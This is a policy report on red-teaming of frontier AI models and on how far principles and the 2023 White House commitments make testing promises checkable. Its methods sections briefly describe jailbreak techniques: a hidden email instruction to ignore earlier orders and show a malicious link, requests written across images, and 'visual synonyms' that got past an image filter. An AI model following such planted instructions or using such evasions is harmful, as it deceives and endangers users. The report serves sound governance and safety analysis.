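# Red-teaming requirements for frontier AI models: from general principles to checkable commitments

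## What red-teaming is and when a promise to do it can be checked

Red-teaming is a structured attempt, by people or automated tools acting as adversaries, to make an AI system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. This report mainly covers the red-teaming of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), frontier developers use both their own staff and outside specialists to attack a model before release. They then summarise the findings in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Since 2023, when leading US developers promised the White House that they would red-team their models, governments have included testing in orders, laws, codes and standards.

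These texts vary widely in how precisely they describe the testing. Only some are precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company did what it promised, and a first reading doesn't always show which ones.

### Where the practice comes from

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union (red) against the United States (blue) (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security then adopted the idea. In June 1997, for example, the National Security Agency played the red team in a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. The AI field borrowed the term from cybersecurity, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they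 had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Judging the results of red-teaming became harder when the practice moved from computer networks to chatbots. An intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer about explosives is harmless chemistry or a recipe.

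### How a red team attacks a model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team first asks what real-world damage a system could do, then works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. For example, if an assistant summarises a user's emails, a scammer could send that user a message with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to ignore its earlier orders and display a malicious link. The harm is stolen data or an infected computer, and the weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are reading.

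*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing which version of a model to attack. Testers can see raw abilities in an early version without safeguards, but customers won't use that version. They will use the finished product, with its filters and monitoring, but by the time testers can attack it, the public has it too.

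Testers also need access to the model, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

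Testers then attack the model. They write some attacks by hand, and these can be crude. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when they wrote the same kind of request across an image. Automated attacks use a second AI model, which drafts a prompt and revises it based on the target's replies until something works. Teams often combine the two methods, with people finding a promising line of attack and software producing hundreds of variants.

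Testers record what they find, usually as the prompt and reply with a category of harm and a severity rating. Other people may fix the problems. At Microsoft, for example, the red team only identifies problems, and the product teams fix them. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past the ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it deployed the system. Developers can later rerun the recorded attacks to check whether the fixes still work as the model changes.

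Red-teaming is internal when the developer's own employees do it, and external when other people do it, whether or not the developer selects or pays them. "External" is therefore a weaker term than "independent", since it includes a consultant whom the developer chose, paid and bound to secrecy.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is any systematic test of a model's abilities or behaviour, and red-teaming is the adversarial kind. A more familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that every model answers. Benchmark scores can be compared across models, but they cover only the harms that the question writers thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist on distinguishing red-teaming from benchmarking for this reason. When their team wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams, no ready-made test existed, so they connected the model to speech software and built an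 automated scammer.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the results, and warns that an exercise that finds no risk does not show that the risk is low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

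Red-teaming produces a list of problems, whereas an audit compares a system or an organisation with a stated standard and reaches a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. This difference is awkward for regulators, who would like a verdict but have chosen a method designed to find faults.

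### How much real exercises differ

If everyone ran roughly the same exercise, a promise to red-team, with no further detail, might be informative enough. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at DEF CON. They worked from public documents, so they could describe only what the organisers disclosed.

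The six exercises had purposes ranging from testing for specific national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisers handpicked experts, others recruited crowdworkers or members of the public, and some used language models as attackers. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pursue easy successes, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only three of the six resulted in published examples of specific bad behaviour, one of them with a full set of 38,961 attacks.

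All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. A developer may reasonably fix a problem and then release, but the developers often gave so little detail about their fixes that Feffer and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were adequate. They conclude that red-teaming "verges on security theater" when it is offered as an answer to every regulatory worry. They still see some use in it, because in every case it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

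Another complication is that 69 of the 104 research papers they surveyed dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt with risks that people agree are dangerous, such as leaks of private data.

Red-teaming practice has grown since then but has not become standardized. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions. One team might be told little more than "make the AI behave badly", while another might be given a named risk with a list of subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

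To measure how much this matters, they then had a language model rewrite five real instruction sheets for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Only the instructions and the target varied. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

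These results call for caution because software stood in for human testers and a single AI judge scored the replies. The figure for worked examples may also reflect other features of the sheets that contained them. Still, the comparison between harms and models is enough to support the main conclusion, that a success rate published without its instructions is "uninterpretable", because a low rate could mean either a robust model or a badly briefed team.

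Practitioners don't share a definition of red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, most of them academics. Twenty thought of the work as a search through an endless space of possible prompts, and two as the detection of content already defined as harmful. *Organization Matters* (2025) found another split in industry. Contractors described a simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while technology companies' own staff described something closer to interpretation and judgement. So a company that promises "red-teaming" without giving details has committed itself to rather little.

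### Decidable and visible

An outsider can check a promise only if it meets two conditions. It must be decidable, meaning that its wording settles what counts as keeping or breaking it. It must also be visible, meaning that the evidence needed to judge compliance reaches someone outside the company who can assess it. That could be the public, but a regulator or an inspector with access to the files is enough.

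A promise can be clear about what would break it without outsiders being able to check whether it has been kept, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains an example of each. On paying outside assessors, OpenAI writes: "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." A single contract with a bonus for a favourable result would clearly break this promise. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside it contain no payment terms, and one of them makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor can see its own contract but may not freely discuss it, and cannot see anyone else's, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the promise holds for every contract.

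In the same post OpenAI writes that it "regularly" makes such assessments public. Publications are visible by nature, and anyone can count them. What nobody can say is how many would be too few. Would one a year be regular? Would one for every major model? (If "regularly" means a large share of all assessments, the promise is worse off still, because a reader would then need a count of the unpublished ones.)

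### Eight questions for any testing promise

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 study with a long bank of questions for people planning an exercise. Most of what matters for judging a promise fits into eight:

1. Which models does it cover?
2. Who does the testing?
3. For which harms do they test?
4. What access do the testers get, and how much time and effort do they put in?
5. When does the testing take place?
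6. What result counts as a failure?
7. What must the company do after a failure?
8. What does the company disclose, and to whom?

The first seven bear mainly on whether a promise is decidable, and the eighth on whether it is visible.

The sentence "we test our models before release" only partly answers two of the eight questions and doesn't address the other six, even though it sounds definite.

The promise only partly specifies which models will be tested and when. "Our models" might mean every model or only the major ones, and it is unclear whether an update to an existing model counts. A model that the company uses only internally is never released. "Before release" rules out starting tests after launch, but it still allows a company to test an early version, change it for three months and then ship something the testers never saw.

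Either employees or hired outsiders could do the testing and satisfy the sentence. The choice matters because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, given their conflicting interests, and external teams often have no power to block one. The sentence also doesn't specify which harms to test for, so a company could test for rude language and ignore biological weapons. It could even skip red-teaming and use a fixed set of questions, since that is also a test.

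A developer can truthfully say that its model was red-teamed even if the testers had very little access and put in very little effort. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An afternoon of testing would also have been enough to say that the model was red-teamed.

What counts as failure is perhaps the hardest of the eight to specify. A pass criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that separates acceptable from unacceptable. An obvious candidate is a ceiling on the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge scores as successful. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that different studies use this term for different quantities. Some count single attempts, and others make many attempts and count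 the best. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries on average. Its success rate is 1% when scored on single attempts, but about 63% when the attacker gets a hundred independent tries and needs only one to work. A ceiling of 5% would pass the model on the first count and fail it on the second. A harmful reply is also not always a measure of harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that exercises tend to stop once such a reply appears, and that reports on them rarely compare it with what a determined person could have found through an ordinary web search.

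The promise also requires no action after a failed test, so a company could discover a grave problem and release the model the next morning without breaking it.

Finally, the sentence does not cover disclosure, and even generous arrangements limit it. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an external evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR considerable access, including to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. In an opening note on its independence, METR said that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication.

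## What AI principles said about testing before 2023

Before 2023, many public texts on responsible AI were collections of principles. A principle states a goal or value, such as "AI should be safe", without naming a particular action. Three of the best-known texts, from 2017 to 2019, contain almost nothing about testing. Two American texts, from October 2022 and January 2023, describe pre-deployment testing in some detail but don't require any company to do it.

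### Asilomar, Google and the OECD

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference on beneficial AI, and about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. The sixth of the 23 principles is that AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". It does not require any person or company to do anything. The fifth does apply to teams developing AI, who should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but it does not list any standards. Another principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves. None of the 23 mentions a test, and it is hard to think of anything a developer could have done that would clearly have violated them.

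The word "verifiably" suggests that somebody should be able to check, but the principle doesn't specify who, and a developer could always answer that verification wasn't feasible yet. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on this principle for the institute, Conn (2017) compared AI with a new car, which has to pass safety tests to satisfy regulators and the public. A car maker can find out which tests the car must pass and who will judge the results, but an AI developer couldn't learn either from the Asilomar principles.

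Google published principles for its own conduct in June 2018, after what 9to5Google (2018) described as a backlash among its employees. Under one of its seven objectives, "Be built and tested for safety", Google wrote, "In appropriate cases, we will test AI technologies in constrained environments". It also promised to monitor them after deployment. The company called its principles "concrete standards", but it alone decided which cases were appropriate, so it could have released an untested product without breaking its promise if it had judged that testing wasn't appropriate. Google would clearly have broken the promise only if it had never tested anything, and outsiders would have had no way of finding that out.

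The same page contains a promise that, unlike the sentence on testing, could be checked. Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people. A contract to build a guided missile would have broken that promise, so Google could write a checkable commitment when it wanted to rule something out.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the third text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is addressed to the governments that adhere to it and to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including those who only operate it. It says that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, so that they "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", and that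 AI actors should manage risk systematically at each phase of a system's life. A company with no risk management at all would fall short of this, but little else clearly would, because the duty varies with the actor's role, the context and the actor's ability to act.

The OECD also did not define "unreasonable". Its explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, points to consumer-protection law and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. The 2019 text mentions testing in only two places. It includes "verification and validation" in its definition of an AI system's life cycle. It also advises governments to consider offering controlled environments for trying out AI systems, to speed up the move from research to deployment.

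### Two American texts that describe the testing

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is far more specific. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and is meant for any government or company that builds or uses one. It was written mostly with single-purpose systems in mind, such as a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted and that performed worse in an independent study than its designer had claimed.

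The White House wrote that "systems should undergo extensive testing before deployment." It said developers should use both automated and human-led tests, in conditions as close as possible to real use. They should compare the results with how well people already do the job, and treat human performance as the minimum. If the results are poor, not deploying the system should be an option. The risks developers look for should include deliberate misuse. Researchers, journalists and other independent evaluators should get "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system" in its deployment-ready version, and nobody should be able to revoke that access without a verified reason. Developers should report the results regularly, and publicly whenever possible.

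This passage at least partly answers most of the eight questions that determine whether an outsider can check a testing promise. It even includes a rudimentary pass criterion, which is comparison with human performance. That baseline is sensible for a sepsis predictor but less so for a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of different jobs and which may be dangerous because it is good at some of them.

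A company that released a hiring algorithm without any testing would clearly have departed from the Blueprint, but it would not have broken a promise, because no company had promised to follow it. According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

Three months later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is addressed to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and its central sentence is "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation." Its more detailed items say that organisations should document their test sets, metrics and tools, and involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Before deployment,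 they should show that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within their risk tolerance. If the risk is unacceptable, they should stop until they can manage it.

NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets one, each organisation should define a reasonable tolerance for itself. A company can therefore choose its own standard and then judge whether it has met it. The framework is also voluntary, its actions are not "a checklist", and users may select the categories that suit them, so a company could skip a particular test and still say that it follows the framework.

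NIST left so much open for a technical reason. It said that experts did not agree on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk, and that earlier guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI. Its framework does not mention red-teaming by name.

By January 2023, Google had publicly promised to test, but its promise covered very little. The two agencies had described testing in detail in separate documents, including much that no one had promised to do.

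### The case for principles

These texts were kept general partly because countries and companies can agree on general statements. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines and found five themes that each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Avoiding harm, which included safety and security, appeared in 60. The OECD turned this kind of agreement into a formal text, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month after its adoption.

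These counts overstate how much the documents agreed. Jobin and colleagues found large differences in how the documents defined each principle and what they said should be done about it. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, for example, but some called for developers to publish source code, while others called for them to disclose a system's limitations or how it used data. Thirteen documents did not specify an audience. None of the documents was issued by an African or South American country on its own.

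A second reason was durability. The OECD wanted a standard "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expressed the same hope for his company's rules. There is some evidence that this worked. A 2024 review found the Recommendation still "fully relevant", including to generative AI, though the OECD was reviewing its own work and revised the text in 2023 and 2024. The current version lists "test, evaluate, verify and validate" as a phase in a system's life but doesn't specify what tests anyone should run.

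The best reason for not specifying tests is probably that the right tests depend on context. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy expected that school security systems and automated medical diagnosis, for instance, would need their own guidance, and a list of tests that suited one would be useless for the other. This is a good argument for letting somebody else fill in the details, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will.

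### Mittelstadt's objection and the replies

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubted that developers would work out the details of AI principles well. He observed that these principles closely resembled the classic principles of medical ethics, which seem to work in medicine. But medicine has a great deal besides principles, he argued, and he named four things that AI development lacked.

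- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to patients, which means that they must put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes that kind of duty to its shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, and the profession has repeatedly revised its standards, often after terrible failures.
- Medicine has tried and tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing. Doctors rarely reason from a high-level principle at the bedside, because hospital policies and precedents have already done much of that work.
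- Medicine has legal and professional mechanisms for holding people to account.

The third item bears most directly on testing. Mittelstadt argued that turning a principle into a practical requirement takes a series of further decisions, each of which needs its own justification. Two companies that agree AI should be safe may still disagree about whether to test if a model can help with biological weapons, and about which result should stop a release. Until those decisions are made, developers interpret the principle "as they see fit", and policymakers can point to it as a reason not to regulate. He conceded that vague wording can, at best, leave room to adapt requirements to the context.

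Defenders of principles accepted much of this. *From What to How* (2019) admits that the gap between principles and practice is large, but argues that designing AI collaboratively would be harder without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) gives a more practical reply, which is that a company's declared principles can act as a "North Star" for its internal auditors, who check before deployment whether a product lives up to them. This answers the complaint that principles never reach the people building the product. It helps outsiders less, because the auditors work for the company and the principles do not oblige it to publish the audit findings.

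The two later American texts break "safe" down into things an organisation can do, which supplies some of the method Mittelstadt had found missing. They do not address his points on duties and accountability.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

In April 2020, 59 researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They saw some use in published principles, because these establish "criteria that a developer concedes are appropriate for evaluating its behavior". But they said outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a developer's behaviour met those criteria. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. AI had little of this support, and they thought developers could start by making verifiable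 claims.

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are likely to be true. A statement is falsifiable if some possible finding would show it to be wrong. "Our AI is safe" isn't falsifiable until somebody explains what "safe" means. A hypothetical developer could instead claim that twenty outside testers spent 200 hours attacking the final version of a model and that none of them got working instructions for making a nerve agent. If that claim were false, the testers and their logs could show it. Brundage and colleagues ask for evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, not for certainty or mathematical proof. They also acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified at all.

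Most of the report describes mechanisms for producing such evidence, from secure hardware to sharing information about accidents. Red-team exercises are one of them. The report argues that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong or how people will misuse them, and that someone who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. A developer that wants to make a verifiable claim about safety therefore needs a process for finding problems that would count against it.

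The paper argued that knowing a company has a red team should increase trust only to the extent that effective practices "exist and are demonstrably employed". In 2020 those practices were at an early stage, and few developers had the relevant expertise. The paper suggested forming a community of red-teamers from several organisations, which would spread the cost and let smaller companies benefit. It also warned that a community that always attacked in the same way could create a false sense of security, and it left open how the community would handle trade secrets.

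Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and share "best practices and tools" for doing so, but did not ask them to share the findings. A company that adopted only this recommendation could gather plenty of evidence and keep all of it private. They saw red-teaming mainly as a use of a company's internal resources and proposed other mechanisms for involving outsiders. Third-party auditors, for example, could see confidential information and might assess the quality of the red-teaming.

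The recommendation also left open which systems to attack, for which harms and with what consequences. But it specified an action, unlike "AI should be safe", so a developer that had never red-teamed anything would not have followed it. It was advice, and no company had publicly agreed to take it until 2023, when the White House obtained that agreement from a group of named companies.

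## The red-teaming promise in the 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden to announce eight voluntary commitments on AI, the first of which was to red-team their models. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 26 July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to sixteen.

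The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, opens with an older-style general principle, that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe". Numbered commitments follow, each with a one-sentence heading and some detail underneath.

### What the companies promised to do

In the heading of commitment 1, companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. A company would break this promise by using only its own staff or only outside contractors. This makes "internal and external" one of the easier phrases in the document to test a company against, although a single outside consultant would satisfy the "external" part.

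The heading commits the companies to red-teaming, but the text below it commits them to "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for "all major public releases of new models within scope". Under a literal reading, a company that designed a regime and never ran it would satisfy this sentence, though it would break the commitment in the heading. The White House presumably didn't intend that. The adjectives don't help much either, since it's hard to say when a regime becomes detailed.

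The words "major," "public" and "new" weaken the word "all." Each company can decide which releases are too minor to count as "major." "Public" excludes models that a company uses only internally, and perhaps those it sells to a few selected customers. It is unclear whether a retrained version of an existing model counts as "new."

The regime must include "drawing on independent domain experts", such as a biologist who knows which steps in growing a pathogen are difficult. The companies didn't specify what the experts must be independent of. Microsoft (2023) used "independent" in two ways in a paper on its own commitments, dated two days before the announcement. For high-risk applications, it promised testers "independent of the product teams", which many Microsoft employees are. For highly capable models that it might train itself, it promised testing by "one or more independent experts,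 external to Microsoft, prior to release". One expert is a low minimum, but this promise is easier to check than the shared commitment. Microsoft would break it by releasing such a model before an outside expert had tested it.

In designing the regime, the companies must give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon;
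- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find or exploit a weakness in software;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including its capacity to control physical ones;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

This list is probably the largest advance on earlier texts. A company that never tested for self-replication would have broken its promise, whereas nobody could have concluded that from "AI should be safe". But it is unclear how much attention counts as "significant". A few dozen questions about viruses might be enough, or it might take months of work with specialists.

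According to the cyber item, such capabilities also have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A strong hacking ability that a red team finds is therefore not necessarily a fault, and the company decides whether it is.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the items on tool use and self-replication. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), she said they didn't sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks" and attributed them to hype about artificial general intelligence. The item on tool use has proved more relevant than she expected. The hidden email instruction that Microsoft's red team describes is an ordinary example. Self-replication was more speculative in 2023, but developers can test for an ability without assuming that a model has it.

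The companies also promised to publish their "red-teaming and safety procedures" (commitment 1) and a report for every significant new public release within scope (commitment 6). Each release report "should include" the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

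A company may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. Some such exception is necessary, because a full account of how testers obtained instructions for a nerve agent would help the next person to try. But the company decides when to use the exception, and it applies to the results that outsiders would find hardest to get any other way. The exception covers safety evaluations, not adversarial testing, so a company that used it to withhold every red-team finding would have a weak case. It would have a stronger case if it published one sentence stating that testers had found problems and engineers had reduced them.

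The law firm WilmerHale complained in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies hadn't said how often they would report or in how much detail. The complaint about detail is right, but the one about frequency is not quite fair, since a report is due with each significant release and anyone can notice when one is missing.

### Google's promises of 2018 and 2023

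In 2018, Google promised to test AI in "constrained environments" in "appropriate cases". Google also signed the 2023 commitments, so comparing the two promises shows fairly well what had become more specific. The table applies the eight questions for judging a testing promise to both.

| Question | Google's 2018 sentence | The July 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "Appropriate cases", chosen by Google | Major public releases of new models above the industry frontier |
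| Who tests? | Google | Employees and outsiders, including independent domain experts |
| For which harms? | Not stated | Five named areas |
| What access, time and effort? | "Constrained environments" | Not stated |
| When? | Not stated | Not stated in commitment 1; before release, according to the fact sheet |
| What counts as a failure? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows a failure? | Not stated | Not stated |
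| What does the company disclose? | Nothing | Its procedures and the results of adversarial testing, in a public report |

By 2023 Google had committed to involving outsiders in red-teaming, covering particular harms and publishing something, but it had promised almost nothing about how hard testers would try to break the model or what the company would do if they succeeded.

The companies set no minimum number of testers or hours and did not specify how much access testers would get. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported that it was unclear who the third parties would be or how they would be chosen. Its only example was the DEF CON hacking convention that August, where visitors had less than an hour for each task.

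Commitment 1 doesn't include the words "before release", but the fact sheet published the same day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a promise to test AI systems "before their release". The phrase "fitness for deployment" in commitment 6 also suggests testing before release. It remains unclear which version of the model the testers see. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, asked whether outside experts would get the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that further training might change.

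The commitments set no pass criterion, and they don't require companies to choose their own limits before seeing the results. WilmerHale noted that the companies had not agreed on a common series of tests or benchmarks. If a red team got useful help with a weapon in 3 of 100 attempts, one company might delay the launch and another might consider it a good score, and both could be keeping the promise.

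The commitments also don't require companies to do anything after a bad result. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not said whether senior staff must hear the red team's findings before deciding to release a model. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported that the companies had to disclose risks but not eliminate them, and did not need an outside group's approval to release a model. If a company launched a model it knew to be dangerous but described the danger in its report, it would keep both commitments, though it would neglect the duty in the opening principle to make sure its products are safe.

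Wang, Huang and colleagues ran into these gaps when they scored the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They concluded that the text provides no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough, so they wrote their own. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording wherever they could. Commitment 1 yielded three: whether the company does internal red-teaming, whether it does external red-teaming, and whether it covers the named risks. The text had no wording they could turn into indicators for hours, pass marks or consequences.

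### Which models count as "more powerful"

In July the companies limited their promises about particular models to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model then on the market, and any later model that only equalled the best of them.

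The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has a different scope clause. It covers models that are more powerful overall than the signatory's own best model so far, regardless of what its rivals have built.

Suppose the best model in the industry scores 100 for overall power and one company's best model scores 80.

| Score of the company's new model | July clause (must exceed 100) | September clause (must exceed 80) |
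|---|---|---|
| 105 | Covered | Covered |
| 90 | Not covered | Covered |
| 78 | Not covered | Not covered |

The model at 90 is the best this company has made, and under the July clause the company could release it without any red-teaming. Neither clause covers the model at 78. That model might be a smaller, cheaper version that the company puts into a product with millions of users, and it might have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces.

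The July clause has another odd effect, because the frontier moves whenever anyone releases a better model. If a company plans to release a model scoring 105 on Tuesday and a rival releases one scoring 110 on Monday, the company no longer has to red-team its model, even though the model is no safer than before.

September's wording removes that problem but creates another. It compares a new model with the best one the company has *produced*, whether or not that model has been released. Suppose the company has an unreleased model at 120 and launches a reduced version at 110, when the best model on the market is at 100. The July clause covers the launch because its examples of the frontier are "currently released models", but the September clause, taken literally, does not. This looks like a drafting accident, but it could benefit a company that keeps its strongest models for internal use.

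The change made sense for the companies that were joining. A company far behind GPT-4 would have promised very little under the July clause, because it might not have built a frontier model for years. Under the September clause, a company whose best model scores 20 has to red-team a new one that scores 25. The White House softened this by adding that the five areas need attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is sensible for an image generator, which is unlikely to help anyone culture a virus, but it is circular for a general-purpose model, because one purpose of the test is to find out whether the model has dangerous biological knowledge.

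The September text also adds a phrase about privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Its position in the sentence means it qualifies what the companies "understand" about red-teaming, not what they will do, so its effect is unclear. Nothing in that text extends the new scope clause to the first seven companies. When Apple signed, the White House announced that the company had joined "the voluntary commitments" but did not specify which version.

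These examples use scores, but neither text provides a measure of "overall more powerful". A new model might beat GPT-4 at programming and chemistry but do worse at translation and general knowledge. Its developer could average the results of a set of benchmarks, ask users which model they prefer, or compare the computing power used in training, and these methods might well give different answers. The developer would choose the method, and an outsider who thought a model was in scope would have no agreed way to show it.

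The word "overall" also excludes specialised systems, however dangerous they are. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023) collects comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Tim Fist thought the limit was understandable, because a great many companies could build narrow systems but only a few could build frontier ones, and the seven signatories included most of those few. But his colleague Caleb Withers described a worrying narrow case, in which researchers had "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines so that it proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons.

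Paul Scharre, another of the researchers, was more concerned about companies that publish their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online a day later. A red team that tests a model only with its safeguards on won't learn much about what people can do with the safeguards removed, and the companies did not promise to test for that.

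### The case for a voluntary promise

The White House and the companies most often gave speed as the reason. Biden met the heads of several of the companies in May, and they had agreed on a text by July. *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (Castro and Omaar, 2023) argued that voluntary measures like these take much less time to write and refine than laws. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called AI "a moving target" and told Bloomberg that the government would have to work out the next round of commitments as the technology changed.

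The White House revised the text within eight weeks, which supports the argument. But the September revision added qualifications to the testing promise and did not change how the text dealt with effort, timing, failure or the consequences of failure. Even when a text is easy to revise, it becomes more precise only if somebody asks for more precision.

The White House also presented the commitments as a step toward regulation. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) called them "real" and "concrete" and said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described them as "specific and concrete practices" that lawmakers could draw on. A year later, several people told Transformer that the commitments had let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action (*AI companies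 are falling short on their promises to the White House*).

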